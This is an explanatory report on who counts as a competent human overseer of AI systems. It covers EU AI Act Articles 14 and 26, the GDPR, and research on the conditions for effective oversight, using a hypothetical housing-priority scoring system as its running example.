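# Who counts as a competent human overseer of AI systems, and what knowledge oversight requires

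## What human oversight of AI is and who carries it out

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means monitoring an AI system in use and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. Laws and company policies rely on it when these systems help decide who gets a loan, a diagnosis, a job interview or a welfare payment. The reasoning is that technical safeguards always leave some risk, and that a person can reduce it further. These laws and policies often do not specify who that person should be or what they need to know.

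A hypothetical city has far more homeless applicants than emergency flats. An AI system uses each application and the city's own records to produce a score from 1 to 10, and applicants with high scores go to the top of the waiting list. A caseworker reviews each score. An analyst in the city's data office, who never meets an applicant, monitors the error rates. A woman who went through the process two years ago knows that people sleeping on a friend's sofa tick the box for "has accommodation", so the system treats them as housed. Which of the three is the competent overseer?

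The city is invented, but it closely resembles a US county described in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (Kuo, Jones and colleagues, 2023), where the available housing can serve fewer than half of those who are homeless. A staff member asks the applicant a few filtering questions and presses a button. The system then pulls the applicant's data from county records and estimates how likely certain events are over the next twelve months if the person stays homeless: more than four emergency room visits, a publicly funded stay in a mental health ward, or a jail booking. It produces a score from 1 to 10, and staff put the applicant on the waiting lists that match it. A worker who thinks the score doesn't reflect how vulnerable someone is can use a questionnaire to get a second score. If that also looks wrong, the worker can file a special request,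 though this happens rarely.

### The Dagstuhl definition

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, one or more people monitor the system, often as part of a distributed organisation, and intervene when professional judgement, a fixed criterion or a legal rule gives them reason to. Their oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. The definition came out of a week-long seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025, which brought together researchers from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

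Oversight has to be *deliberate*. A caseworker who happens to notice a strange score has done something useful, but she is an overseer only if the city has given her that job, trained her for it and made room for it in how the office runs. In a checklist on automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, similarly calls for organisations to define oversight clearly, document it and support it with training.

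*Distributed* means that the work may fall to several people. This weakens the question about the city somewhat, because there may be no single competent overseer to find. One person can watch individual outputs while an expert in the field reviews borderline cases and the developers track the system's behaviour over months. But when Gaube and colleagues wrote out the roles for a hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two officially designated overseers.

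To *monitor* a system is to compare what it does with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Gaube and colleagues treat this as a problem of detecting signals, in which the relevant cue has to be available and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The housing case fails the first condition, because nothing on the caseworker's screen shows that "has accommodation" meant a sofa. The former applicant could interpret the answer at once, but she has no access to the screen.

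To *intervene* can mean correcting one output, halting the process, referring a case to someone more senior, or having the system retrained or redesigned. The overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to do so, which are two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out in 2024.

*Effective* oversight comes in three grades, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits, as when the caseworker goes back to the questionnaire because the software is down. In error detection, she must spot a bad score and decide whether to overrule it. In synergy, she must overrule the bad scores and leave the good ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone. A caseworker could be competent at handover but not at synergy, so saying that someone "can oversee" a system is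 of little use without specifying the grade. How much risk reduction is enough is a separate question, and not a purely technical one. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, records its legal working group's view that any threshold of "sufficient" oversight involves a normative judgement.

### Who oversees what

Gaube and colleagues distinguish the task layer, where people and the AI system do the job, from the oversight layer, where people watch how the job gets done and step in. In their example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head scans. The radiologists and emergency doctors who use it to diagnose patients belong to the task layer. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change. Overseers work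 in a cycle in which they monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor again to see what the intervention did.

Human oversight of AI usually has more than one layer, and Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three. They illustrate these with an AI system that scores recorded interviews for how well the applicant fits the job.

| Layer of oversight | What the overseer does | Hiring example (Gaube and colleagues) | Housing case |
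|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Checks single outputs and corrects or stops them before they do harm | A hiring manager ignores the score when bad audio or an unfamiliar accent has spoiled the transcript | The caseworker |
| Systemic | Follows patterns across many outputs; recalibrates, retrains or stops the system | A technician tracks shifts in ratings between groups of applicants | The analyst |
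| Compliance | Enforces legal and contractual duties | A compliance officer judges whether a reported problem amounts to unfairness | Nobody so far; perhaps a city equality officer |

The EDPS guidance *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on real-time oversight, because at that stage a person can still stop a decision before it takes effect. This is plainly right for the applicant with the wrong score, since a correction six months later would come too late to help them through the winter. But some faults are invisible in any single case. The news outlet The Markup (2023) reported that the scoring system for subsidised housing in Los Angeles gave Black and Latino people lower priority scores. Even a very good caseworker could not have seen this disparity in one applicant's case, because it appears only when average scores are compared across groups. After a research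 team working with the city's homelessness agency found a potential racial advantage, the agency planned to drop the tool but kept using it in the meantime because it had no replacement, so successful monitoring did not lead to immediate intervention.

The table does not include the former applicant. Her knowledge is relevant to all three layers, but nobody has assigned her to any of them.

### In the loop and on the loop

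Many writers describe oversight as keeping a "human in the loop", but they use the phrase for very different arrangements, from a person who labels training examples to a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) propose sorting these arrangements by the person's causal role. A person is *in the loop*, or has a constitutive role, if the process cannot produce a result without their contribution. A person is *on the loop*, or has a corrective role, if the process produces results by default without them but they can prevent, change or override a result.

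If a computer acts on its own suggestion only after a human approves it, the human is a gate. If it acts unless the human objects within a short time, the human is a switch. The same person may sit at the same screen with the same information in both cases, and an older scale of automation levels treats them as neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind, because the human's silence blocks the action at a gate but allows it at a switch.

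Now suppose the city rules that no applicant goes on the waiting list until the caseworker has approved the score. On Baum and Laux's account, this puts her in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval, however routine that approval has become. But it does not make her an overseer, a term they reserve for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and placed to monitor the system consciously and to intervene where this substantially reduces the risk. A person who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day may be doing neither.

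She may still be an overseer as well, depending on which process one looks at. The system produces the score of 7 without her, so if she can reject it, she is on the loop for the scoring. The applicant isn't placed on the list until she acts, so she is in the loop for the placement. Baum and Laux treat a self-driving car the same way, with a driver who must set the destination but can only override the choice of route. The staff in the county described by Kuo and colleagues also fit this pattern. They have to press the button and assign the applicant to a list, while the questionnaire lets them correct a score they distrust.

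Even a careful signature should not count as oversight if the rule requires only the signature, because the protection comes from the signer's care and power to refuse, and the rule secures neither. Combining the roles of caseworker and overseer also invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for information oneself, because a caseworker who has to keep the queue moving is part of the process she is supposed to watch. Baum and Laux propose either an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer or a design that reveals disagreements between the caseworker's judgement and an outside benchmark. They concede that neither removes the tension between the two roles.

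People on the loop also differ in when they act. *Synchronous* oversight can stop a result before it takes effect. *Asynchronous* oversight happens afterwards, so an analyst who reads last month's error rates can improve next month's scores but can't change those already issued. *Anticipatory* oversight sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. An example is a rule that the system may not score anyone with under 90 days of records, provided that someone later checks whether 90 is the right number.

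Baum and Laux add a separate dimension, based on how the person thinks. A caseworker who forms her own view of the applicant and compares it with the score is *complementary* to the system. If after some years she comes to see applicants through the system's categories, she has become *hybrid* with it. She may still overrule scores, but her judgement is no longer fully independent of the system.

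### Overseer, operator and evaluator

This report uses three terms for these roles. An *overseer* is a person assigned to monitor an AI system and able to intervene in it. An *operator* uses the system to do the task itself. An *evaluator* judges a system or its outputs, usually before or between uses, with or without the power to change them. Other sources use these terms differently. EDPS, for example, uses "operator" for what this report calls an overseer, someone with the training to supervise a system and the authority to override it.

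One person can fill several of these roles. The caseworker is an operator when she uses the score to place an applicant and an overseer when she asks whether the score is fit to use. The analyst is an overseer if she can have the system changed or stopped, and an evaluator if nobody acts on her monthly report.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a field study that shows how easily an overseer can slip towards being an evaluator. Eight tutors on a university statistics course read anonymised chats between an AI learning assistant and 159 students, and commented on at least five conversations a week, which the paper classes as asynchronous oversight. But over the three months the tutors' comments went into the model only once, because the lecturer first wanted to check their quality, and the tutors remained unsure whether their interventions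 mattered. For most of the term, they were closer to evaluators than overseers.

The former applicant is not yet even an evaluator, because nobody has asked her for her views. Kuo and colleagues did ask people like her. They used comic strips with a blank panel to fill in to take current and former homeless people, county workers and service providers through eight parts of the housing system's design, and participants who knew nothing about AI gave specific criticism. The participants were evaluators, because other people still controlled the system. The EDPS regards feedback from the people a system produces results about as an essential input for its overseers. One speaker at Dagstuhl went further and described users who investigate and publicise algorithmic failures as performing "everyday oversight". These users do find harms that formal audits miss, but their work is evaluation because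 they have neither an assignment nor a means of intervening.

The operator of an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps on its own, tends to be its overseer as well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents ask their users for approval as they work, so someone who only wanted a task done also has to judge whether each step is safe. Few of these users were chosen or prepared to make such judgments.

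### From control rooms to AI

Mitchell and colleagues trace the "human in the loop" to aviation, where the human prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and machine learning, where human responses help to train the system. It was the aviation strand, along with research on industrial plants, that shaped human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Khadar, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *AI CHAOS! 2nd Workshop on the Challenges for Human Oversight*, call oversight a core challenge for that field, which has to decide whether oversight is feasible and desirable in a given setting before designing for it. A working group at Dagstuhl spoke of "old human factors wine in a new bottle", suggesting that the challenge is not entirely new.

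Much of the older thinking about human oversight comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on process plants with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge, a psychologist, observed that automation leaves the human operator with two kinds of task: monitoring the automatic system, and taking over or calling for help when it goes wrong. Monitoring is hard because even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour over a display on which almost nothing happens. Taking over is also hard, because it requires a feel for the current state of the plant. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to develop it.

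Bainbridge's most serious irony is that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot verify its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the computer was brought in because human judgement was thought inadequate. The caseworker faces a version of this task whenever a score is based on county records that she has no time to open.

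## What the law requires of an overseer

Bainbridge doubted that a person could check a machine that does the job better than they do. European law nevertheless requires organisations to appoint people for much the same task. The main text is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that ranks AI systems by risk and places most of its duties on "high-risk" ones. These include systems that affect access to education, employment and essential services (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). If the city with too few emergency flats were in the EU, its scoring system would probably count as high-risk.

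The Act divides the work between a *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and a *deployer*, which uses it. In the housing case, a software firm would be the provider and the city would be the deployer.

### Five abilities

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists five things an overseer must be able to do:

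- (a) Understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including for anomalies and unexpected performance. The caseworker would need to know, for instance, about the applicants on friends' sofas whom the system misses.
- (b) Remain aware of their own possible automation bias.
- (c) Interpret the output correctly. A caseworker who takes the housing score for a direct measure of need, when it is a forecast, has misread it.
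- (d) Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- (e) Intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

This list is closer to a design specification than to a set of qualifications for the overseer. The provider must supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to do these things. On that wording, a software firm doesn't breach Article 14 merely because one caseworker misunderstands the system's scores, if the interface and documentation would have let a suitable person understand them.

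Point (b), which requires only awareness of automation bias, is the least demanding. A caseworker can understand the bias and still approve every score because the queue is long. The EDPS cites research in which trainees who experienced real system failures during training became less prone to the bias, which suggests that practice matters more than a warning.

Point (c) is easy to neglect. In 2010, courts in the Basque Country began using a tool to predict severe partner violence. According to the EDPS, judges and police officers often lacked the training to interpret its scores, and some followed its recommendations without evaluating them.

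Point (e) assumes that a safe state exists. A stop button would not have helped the Los Angeles homelessness agency, which had no replacement for its scoring tool. Gardhouse and colleagues think the problem is harder with AI agents. An emergency switch that shuts an agent down on certain triggers works only if someone has foreseen those triggers, and an agent that has taken an irreversible step may have no safe state to return to. Article 14 also does not cover the many agents that fall outside the high-risk category.

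The article sets a minimum number of overseers in only one case. When a remote biometric identification system, such as one that recognises faces at a distance, identifies someone, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

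### What the deployer owes

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. As the deployer, the city, rather than the software firm, therefore chooses the overseer and is responsible for the choice.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must make sure that any input data they control are relevant and sufficiently representative. This last duty arguably covers the sofa problem, since the misleading tick-box is on the city's own form.

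The Act is less clear about how far the deployer must carry out the oversight measures that the provider has designed. The provider can build measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act never obliges deployers to implement the specified measures, because the general duty to follow instructions doesn't clearly extend to setting up complex oversight. Article 26(3) suggests otherwise. It protects the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which makes little sense unless the deployer is expected to implement them. But the Act doesn't state this duty explicitly, so a deployer that wants to do the minimum could argue that it doesn't exist.

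Formal authority can also mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the formal power to override it. The EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A regulator who asked only whether the advisers had authority would have found that they did. The phrase "necessary support" in Article 26 gives a regulator some basis for asking about these other conditions.

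### When the duties apply

Neither article applies yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them, partly because the technical standards that providers would rely on were late. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives two dates:

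- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and public benefits.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, which Annex I lists.

The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Under its transitional rule, the Act will apply to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. A city that launched its housing score today could therefore run it unchanged for more than three and a half years before the Act required it to appoint a competent overseer.

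Article 4 imposes a related duty, which has applied since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" among their staff. Since the 2026 amendment, they need only take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Article 26's stricter wording still applies to people who oversee high-risk systems, but the literacy rule now gives little help in working out what "necessary competence" means.

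### The GDPR and meaningful involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based *solely* on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

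The AI Act requires a deployer of a high-risk system to have an overseer whatever else it does. Under the GDPR, involving a human can take a decision outside Article 22 altogether, which gives an organisation a reason to add one who does very little. Data protection authorities anticipated this in their joint guidelines on automated decisions, which require meaningful involvement, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. That standard applies to a single decision, so a caseworker could meet it for one applicant without being able to judge whether the scoring system treats groups fairly. The AI Act's overseer may also have to notice unfair treatment of groups.

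The EDPS would go further, recommending that where people lean heavily on a system's recommendations, deployers should presume that the process is automated and organise oversight accordingly. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool.

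Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already enforce human oversight requirements that are similar to Europe's but less specific, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

### The EDPS profile of an overseer

The AI Act names the qualities an overseer needs but does not describe them. The closest thing to a job description from an EU body is in the EDPS's TechDispatch of September 2025, a technical briefing that offers no legal interpretation and does not commit the EDPS to a policy. It lists two personal qualities an overseer needs, in addition to training and the authority to override.

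One is expertise, where the task calls for it. Some outputs are difficult or impossible to challenge without specialist knowledge. The briefing gives the examples of medical scans and mortgage credit scores, which perhaps only someone with expertise in radiology or finance can oversee effectively. It doesn't claim that every overseer needs a professional background.

Sterz and colleagues, who assess Article 14 against their own conditions for effective oversight, say the overseer should also have "fitting intentions", which means striving for results that are fair and do no undue harm. Article 26 has no equivalent. Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how oversight can fail even when staff might well pass a test of competence and authority. From 2016 to 2019 the scheme matched tax data against what welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two differed. On the EDPS's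 account, staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override the notices, but management put volume ahead of accuracy and many employees processed them without proper review.

The briefing is most concrete on training. Overseers should learn:

- how the system works in general, and what it can and cannot do;
- examples of its failures, and how to respond to the common ones;
- the procedures and tools for approving, rejecting or correcting an output;
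- what their review is for, including which kind of error does more damage;
- criteria for a good decision, where no objective right answer exists.

The advice about errors would change how the caseworker reads her scores. Someone scored too high may get a flat they could have waited for, while someone scored too low may be left outside all winter. If the city considers the second error worse, it should tell her to look hardest at the low scores, which a person with a full queue is most likely to skip.

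### How competent is competent enough

Article 26 requires overseers to have the *necessary* competence but sets no threshold, such as a qualification, minimum training or an exam. If a city appointed a temporary clerk who had watched a one-hour video, it could not tell from the article alone whether the clerk was competent enough.

In practice, the deployer's records may decide whether an overseer meets the legal requirement. An article for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, advised deployers before the compliance dates moved that they would be judged on evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system and escalate problems. Langer and colleagues sketch a checklist that an auditor might use. The caseworker who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day could pass every item on it, including whether someone has made her aware of overtrust, whether she has had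 adequate training and whether there is a stop button.

The alternative is to test whether the oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe studies in which overseers monitor a system for a set period while researchers record whether the overseers detect faulty outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly. Such studies are expensive and need people trained in experimental methods. Their results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and it is unclear whether a deployer should repeat the studies after every software update or change of staff. Some of the things they would have to measure, such as fairness, also have no agreed right answer. No system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so an overseer who corrects one kind of unfairness may add another.

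How often overseers agree with a system doesn't show how well they catch its errors. An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. Suppose a system makes yes-or-no recommendations and gets 95 out of 100 right. Two officers could each agree with it 95% of the time, but one who overrules only the five wrong recommendations makes 100 correct decisions, while one who overrules five of the right ones makes 90.

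Threat Image Projection, a method from security screening, looks more promising. It inserts fictional threats into screeners' X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the screeners whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends it for keeping overseers alert, and it also produces a detection rate. A city could do the same by putting invented applications with known wrong scores in the caseworker's queue. But somebody has to know which errors to plant. The woman who has been through the process would think of the applicant sleeping on a friend's sofa, whom the analyst might overlook.

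### The case for a flexible standard

There are good reasons not to write a fixed qualification into law. The skills overseers need vary too much between settings. Langer and colleagues point out that overseeing a self-driving vehicle may take sustained vigilance over long periods, while overseeing a hiring or credit system may take training in ethical reasoning. Requiring a degree or licence would also exclude people who gained their knowledge in other ways. Under the current Article 26, the city could appoint the former applicant as an overseer, provided that it trained her and gave her authority and support.

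The other reason is the burden of compliance, though the sources disagree about whether looser rules reduce it. When the European Parliament and Council relaxed the literacy rule, they reasoned that a strict obligation did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, a small business with no compliance department cannot tell whether it is obeying the law and may decide not to use AI at all. Almost any arrangement could also pass as compliant, because a deployer can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible one.

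Both worries are reasonable, but the arguments for flexibility are strong on who may serve as an overseer and much weaker on how a deployer shows that the oversight works. A law could let deployers choose their overseers and still require them, for high-risk uses, to show that those overseers catch a reasonable share of planted errors. Langer and colleagues suggest a milder approach, in which an auditor starts with a checklist and calls for an empirical test if the results are unclear. Some of this may yet come through guidance, since the Act provides for Commission guidelines on applying both articles, with particular attention to small firms and local public authorities.

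### What affected people get

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 gives affected people a part in oversight, but Article 26 does entitle them to information. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, and deployers of Annex III systems must tell people when a system makes or assists decisions about them. Gardhouse and colleagues describe two further provisions. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess in advance which groups a system is likely to affect and how it might harm them, and plan how to handle complaints. People who face a decision with legal or similarly significant effects can also ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

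These provisions, along with the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest a decision, let an applicant start a review of her own case, but they don't let her see the error rates, question the tick-box on everyone else's behalf or have the system stopped. The EDPS recommends more than the law requires, including feedback forms, anonymous error reporting and the involvement of affected communities in designing such systems. Whether affected people should have a legal right to be involved is a separate question from whether they would be good overseers. For now, the city may ask the former applicant what she knows, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require it to.

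## Competence and the other conditions of effective oversight

The AI Act asks for competent overseers without explaining how competence differs from having authority or caring about the work. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to keep these things apart. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably. They arrive at four conditions:

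- *Causal power*: the overseer can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, above all to the risk. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a ranking and report the problem to the provider.
- *Epistemic access*: the overseer has "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation", enough to recognise a risk and an action that would reduce it.
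- *Self-control*: the overseer can decide on any course of action open to them and, having decided, carry it out.
- *Fitting intentions*: the overseer intends to reduce risks, while giving suitable weight to other things, such as the interests of the system's users.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if they meet all four conditions. Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three as what moral responsibility requires, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions.

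### Where competence fits

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions for effective oversight. They define competence at a task roughly as knowing what to do and being able to do it. This overlaps with the conditions of knowledge, power and self-control, so a fifth condition would mostly repeat them. They still think an incompetent overseer is unlikely to oversee a system effectively, and may be unable to.

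Competence should also be kept separate because people carry it from one situation to the next, whereas the four conditions describe a person in a particular situation. The caseworker in the housing office doesn't become less competent when the county's records go offline, but she loses epistemic access until they come back. Competence is best understood as the lasting knowledge and skill that let her gain epistemic access, stay in control of her own work and use her power well. A training course can make her more competent, but it can't give her authority, which comes from her employer and belongs under causal power. Her motivation belongs under intentions.

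Gaube and colleagues instead group skills with authority, willingness, awareness of the situation and coordination with others as parts of an overseer's capability. They ask separately whether an intervention is feasible.

### Four overseers who fail

Suppose the city hires a psychiatrist who has treated homeless patients for twenty years. She marks one score in five as too low, but her notes go into a folder that nobody opens. She meets every condition of effective oversight except causal power, so in practice she is an evaluator rather than the overseer the city thinks it hired. Sterz and colleagues would call her override a pseudo-option, like a stop button that doesn't work, and more expertise would not help her.

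A pseudo-option can be hard to tell from a real but unattractive option, which does count as causal power. The Polish employment advisers could formally overrule the algorithm that sorted job seekers, but some of their managers discouraged it. An adviser who expected trouble for overruling it arguably had the power but lacked the will, which would make this a failure of intention. That classification seems unfair to the adviser and suggests the wrong remedy, since the managers were the ones who needed to change.

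The psychiatrist's manager has the opposite problem. He can switch the scoring system off immediately, but he doesn't know what the scores mean or how to recognize a bad week. Switching it off for good would end the risk of wrong scores but leave the city with no way to rank applicants. Without epistemic access, he can't judge whether that would be worse than risking wrong scores.

His case also shows a limit of the account, which defines effectiveness for one person at a time. If the analyst phones him whenever the error rates drift, and he then stops the system, together they may oversee it well even though she has no power and he has little understanding. Sterz and colleagues allow for several people who are each responsible, but for simplicity they leave out groups whose members are responsible only together, although such groups do much of the oversight in practice.

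At the end of a double shift, the caseworker knows as much about housing as she did that morning and can still override the system's scores, but she is so exhausted that she approves forty of them without taking them in. She is still competent, but she has lost what Sterz and colleagues call self-control, as has someone who is drunk or having a seizure. They say the same of a person whose job of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. An employer can therefore take away an overseer's self-control by designing the job badly.

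Sterz and colleagues imagine a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides its output when it ranks people of colour highly. He has power, knowledge and self-control, so he is fully responsible for what he does, but he causes harm that an overseer is supposed to prevent. Much prejudice is less deliberate. A housing expert may sincerely want fair placements and still read drug users' files with more suspicion than other people's. She then misjudges cases despite her good intentions, which is a failure of epistemic access. The university should remove the racist from his post, but showing the housing expert how her overrides differ between groups of applicants might help her.

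### Whether "if and only if" holds

A caseworker who is rested, well trained and conscientious, and who has a working override, seems to meet all four conditions. She could still approve a score of 3 for a man who should have had an 8 if the county's records omit his two hospital stays in another state.

The definition becomes impossible to refute if we reply that the overseer did not meet its conditions because she lacked knowledge she needed. Any missed error would then prove that some condition had failed, and the city could identify its effective overseers only after the harm was done. Sterz and colleagues partly invite this reply when they write that overseers have enough epistemic access as long as they know enough to achieve their objectives.

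It is better to say that she was effective and missed one anyway. This fits the rest of the account, in which Sterz and colleagues do not expect an overseer's knowledge to be perfect and call an overseer "effective" if she is effective *enough* for the context. They leave open how much is enough. On this reading, the "if" applies to an overseer's general reliability, not to each decision. It also tells the city less than it seems to, because it depends heavily on what counts as "sufficient" knowledge. Only a record of errors caught and missed can show whether a particular caseworker's knowledge is sufficient.

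The "only if" claim is easier to defend. A caseworker who catches errors only for the bonus she gets for each confirmed one, and not out of concern for applicants, still meets the fourth condition, because it requires her to intend to catch errors, whatever her motive. She is therefore not a counterexample. Neither is someone who rejects a bad score by accident, since accidents don't reduce risk reliably.

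The list is therefore more useful for working out why oversight failed than for certifying that it works.

### What Article 14 leaves out

Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the nearly final text of the AI Act. The powers to override and stop a system match causal power and, in their view, self-control. Understanding the system and interpreting its output match epistemic access, and awareness of automation bias bears on both epistemic access and self-control. Fitting intentions have almost no counterpart because the Act regulates actions rather than intentions. Its penalties do, however, give organisations a strong reason to comply.

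This comparison overstates how well the Act covers self-control. A working override lets a tired overseer intervene but does not make them less tired. Sterz and colleagues themselves find it odd that Article 14 singles out automation bias, when exhaustion, low motivation and several other biases can also undermine oversight.

They also point out that the article never mentions the system's *input*. This matters for the applicant on a friend's sofa, because a caseworker can correctly interpret the score of 3 as a forecast of low risk without knowing that it rests on a misleading tick-box. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 expressly requires the overseer to understand the input data.

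### How the job shapes the overseer

Two studies suggest that an overseer's self-control and good intentions depend on the work as well as on character. For the first, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues ran four workshops with twelve people with grading experience, half from computer science and half from psychology. The researchers told them that university rules required a human to check an AI system's marks, and gave them 20 minutes to check two exercises with 41 student answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer.

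Most participants started marking each answer themselves and comparing their mark with the AI's, an approach they later judged inefficient and impossible to complete. One participant knew the task was oversight but said the layout of the answers had brought back old grading habits. The participants had plenty of expertise, but it led them to grade the answers instead of overseeing the AI's grading.

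Some participants felt useless, bored or tired. One concentrated on answers with full marks because this seemed efficient, but felt bad about only ever taking points away. Another member of the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed and had a better experience. Participants wanted to know what their role was and how the AI reached its marks, to contribute something that mattered, and to have contact with other people. When they designed their own interfaces, two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer, which is the kind of decision a city requires when it makes its caseworker approve every score. These groups left it out partly to avoid slipping back into grading.

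The second is the three-month field study by Faas and colleagues of eight tutors overseeing a learning assistant. The tutors were qualified to teach the statistics course, had considerable freedom in how they did the reviews and found the workload manageable. Even so, they described the work as boring, tedious and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Practice did not make them feel more capable either. Only one tutor's questionnaire answers showed a growing sense of mastery between the fifth and ninth weeks.

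In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the conversations, share odd ones with colleagues, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the assistant's instructions. Afterwards, all but one tutor had a greater sense of mastery. The tutors particularly valued being able to filter and share conversations, but they still could not tell whether most of their comments made any difference. Faas and colleagues conclude that interface design cannot make up for the missing link between the overseer's intervention and the system's behaviour. The four conditions are evidently not independent, since too little causal power can weaken an overseer's motivation.

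The tutors also disagreed about what a good answer was. One noticed that they had criticised something in one chat and taken the opposite view in another. Faas and colleagues call this a normative gap. Nobody had decided how the assistant should behave, so the tutors had no fixed standard for what counted as an error. More knowledge of statistics or AI would not have filled this gap. Someone in charge of the course had to choose the standard and take responsibility for it.

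Both studies are small and short. The workshop participants worked on the task for 20 minutes, and the tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface. Both focus mainly on how people experienced the work, and neither measured their performance, such as how many errors they caught. The studies still give good reason to think that job design affects an overseer's attention and motivation, which very likely affect performance.

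### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that no one has shown what this discussion has so far assumed, that a person with the right job, tools and training could do what the law expects. Green reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, as the GDPR does, while others require that officials keep their discretion, as a Canadian directive does, or that human involvement be meaningful. All of them rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's errors. Green reads the evidence as showing that people mostly lack this ability, since they accept bad recommendations and overrule good ones.

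In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article for general readers, uses an example that shows why effective oversight is so hard. An AI tool called DocBot gets 90% of diagnoses right, and the doctors who oversee it get 80% right. If a doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's, then among 100 patients she will be right about 8 of the 10 it misdiagnoses and wrong about 18 of the 90 it diagnoses correctly. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she corrects 8 errors and adds 18, so accuracy falls from 90% to 80%. To improve on DocBot's accuracy, she must know which disagreements to act on, and she can be a good doctor without knowing that.

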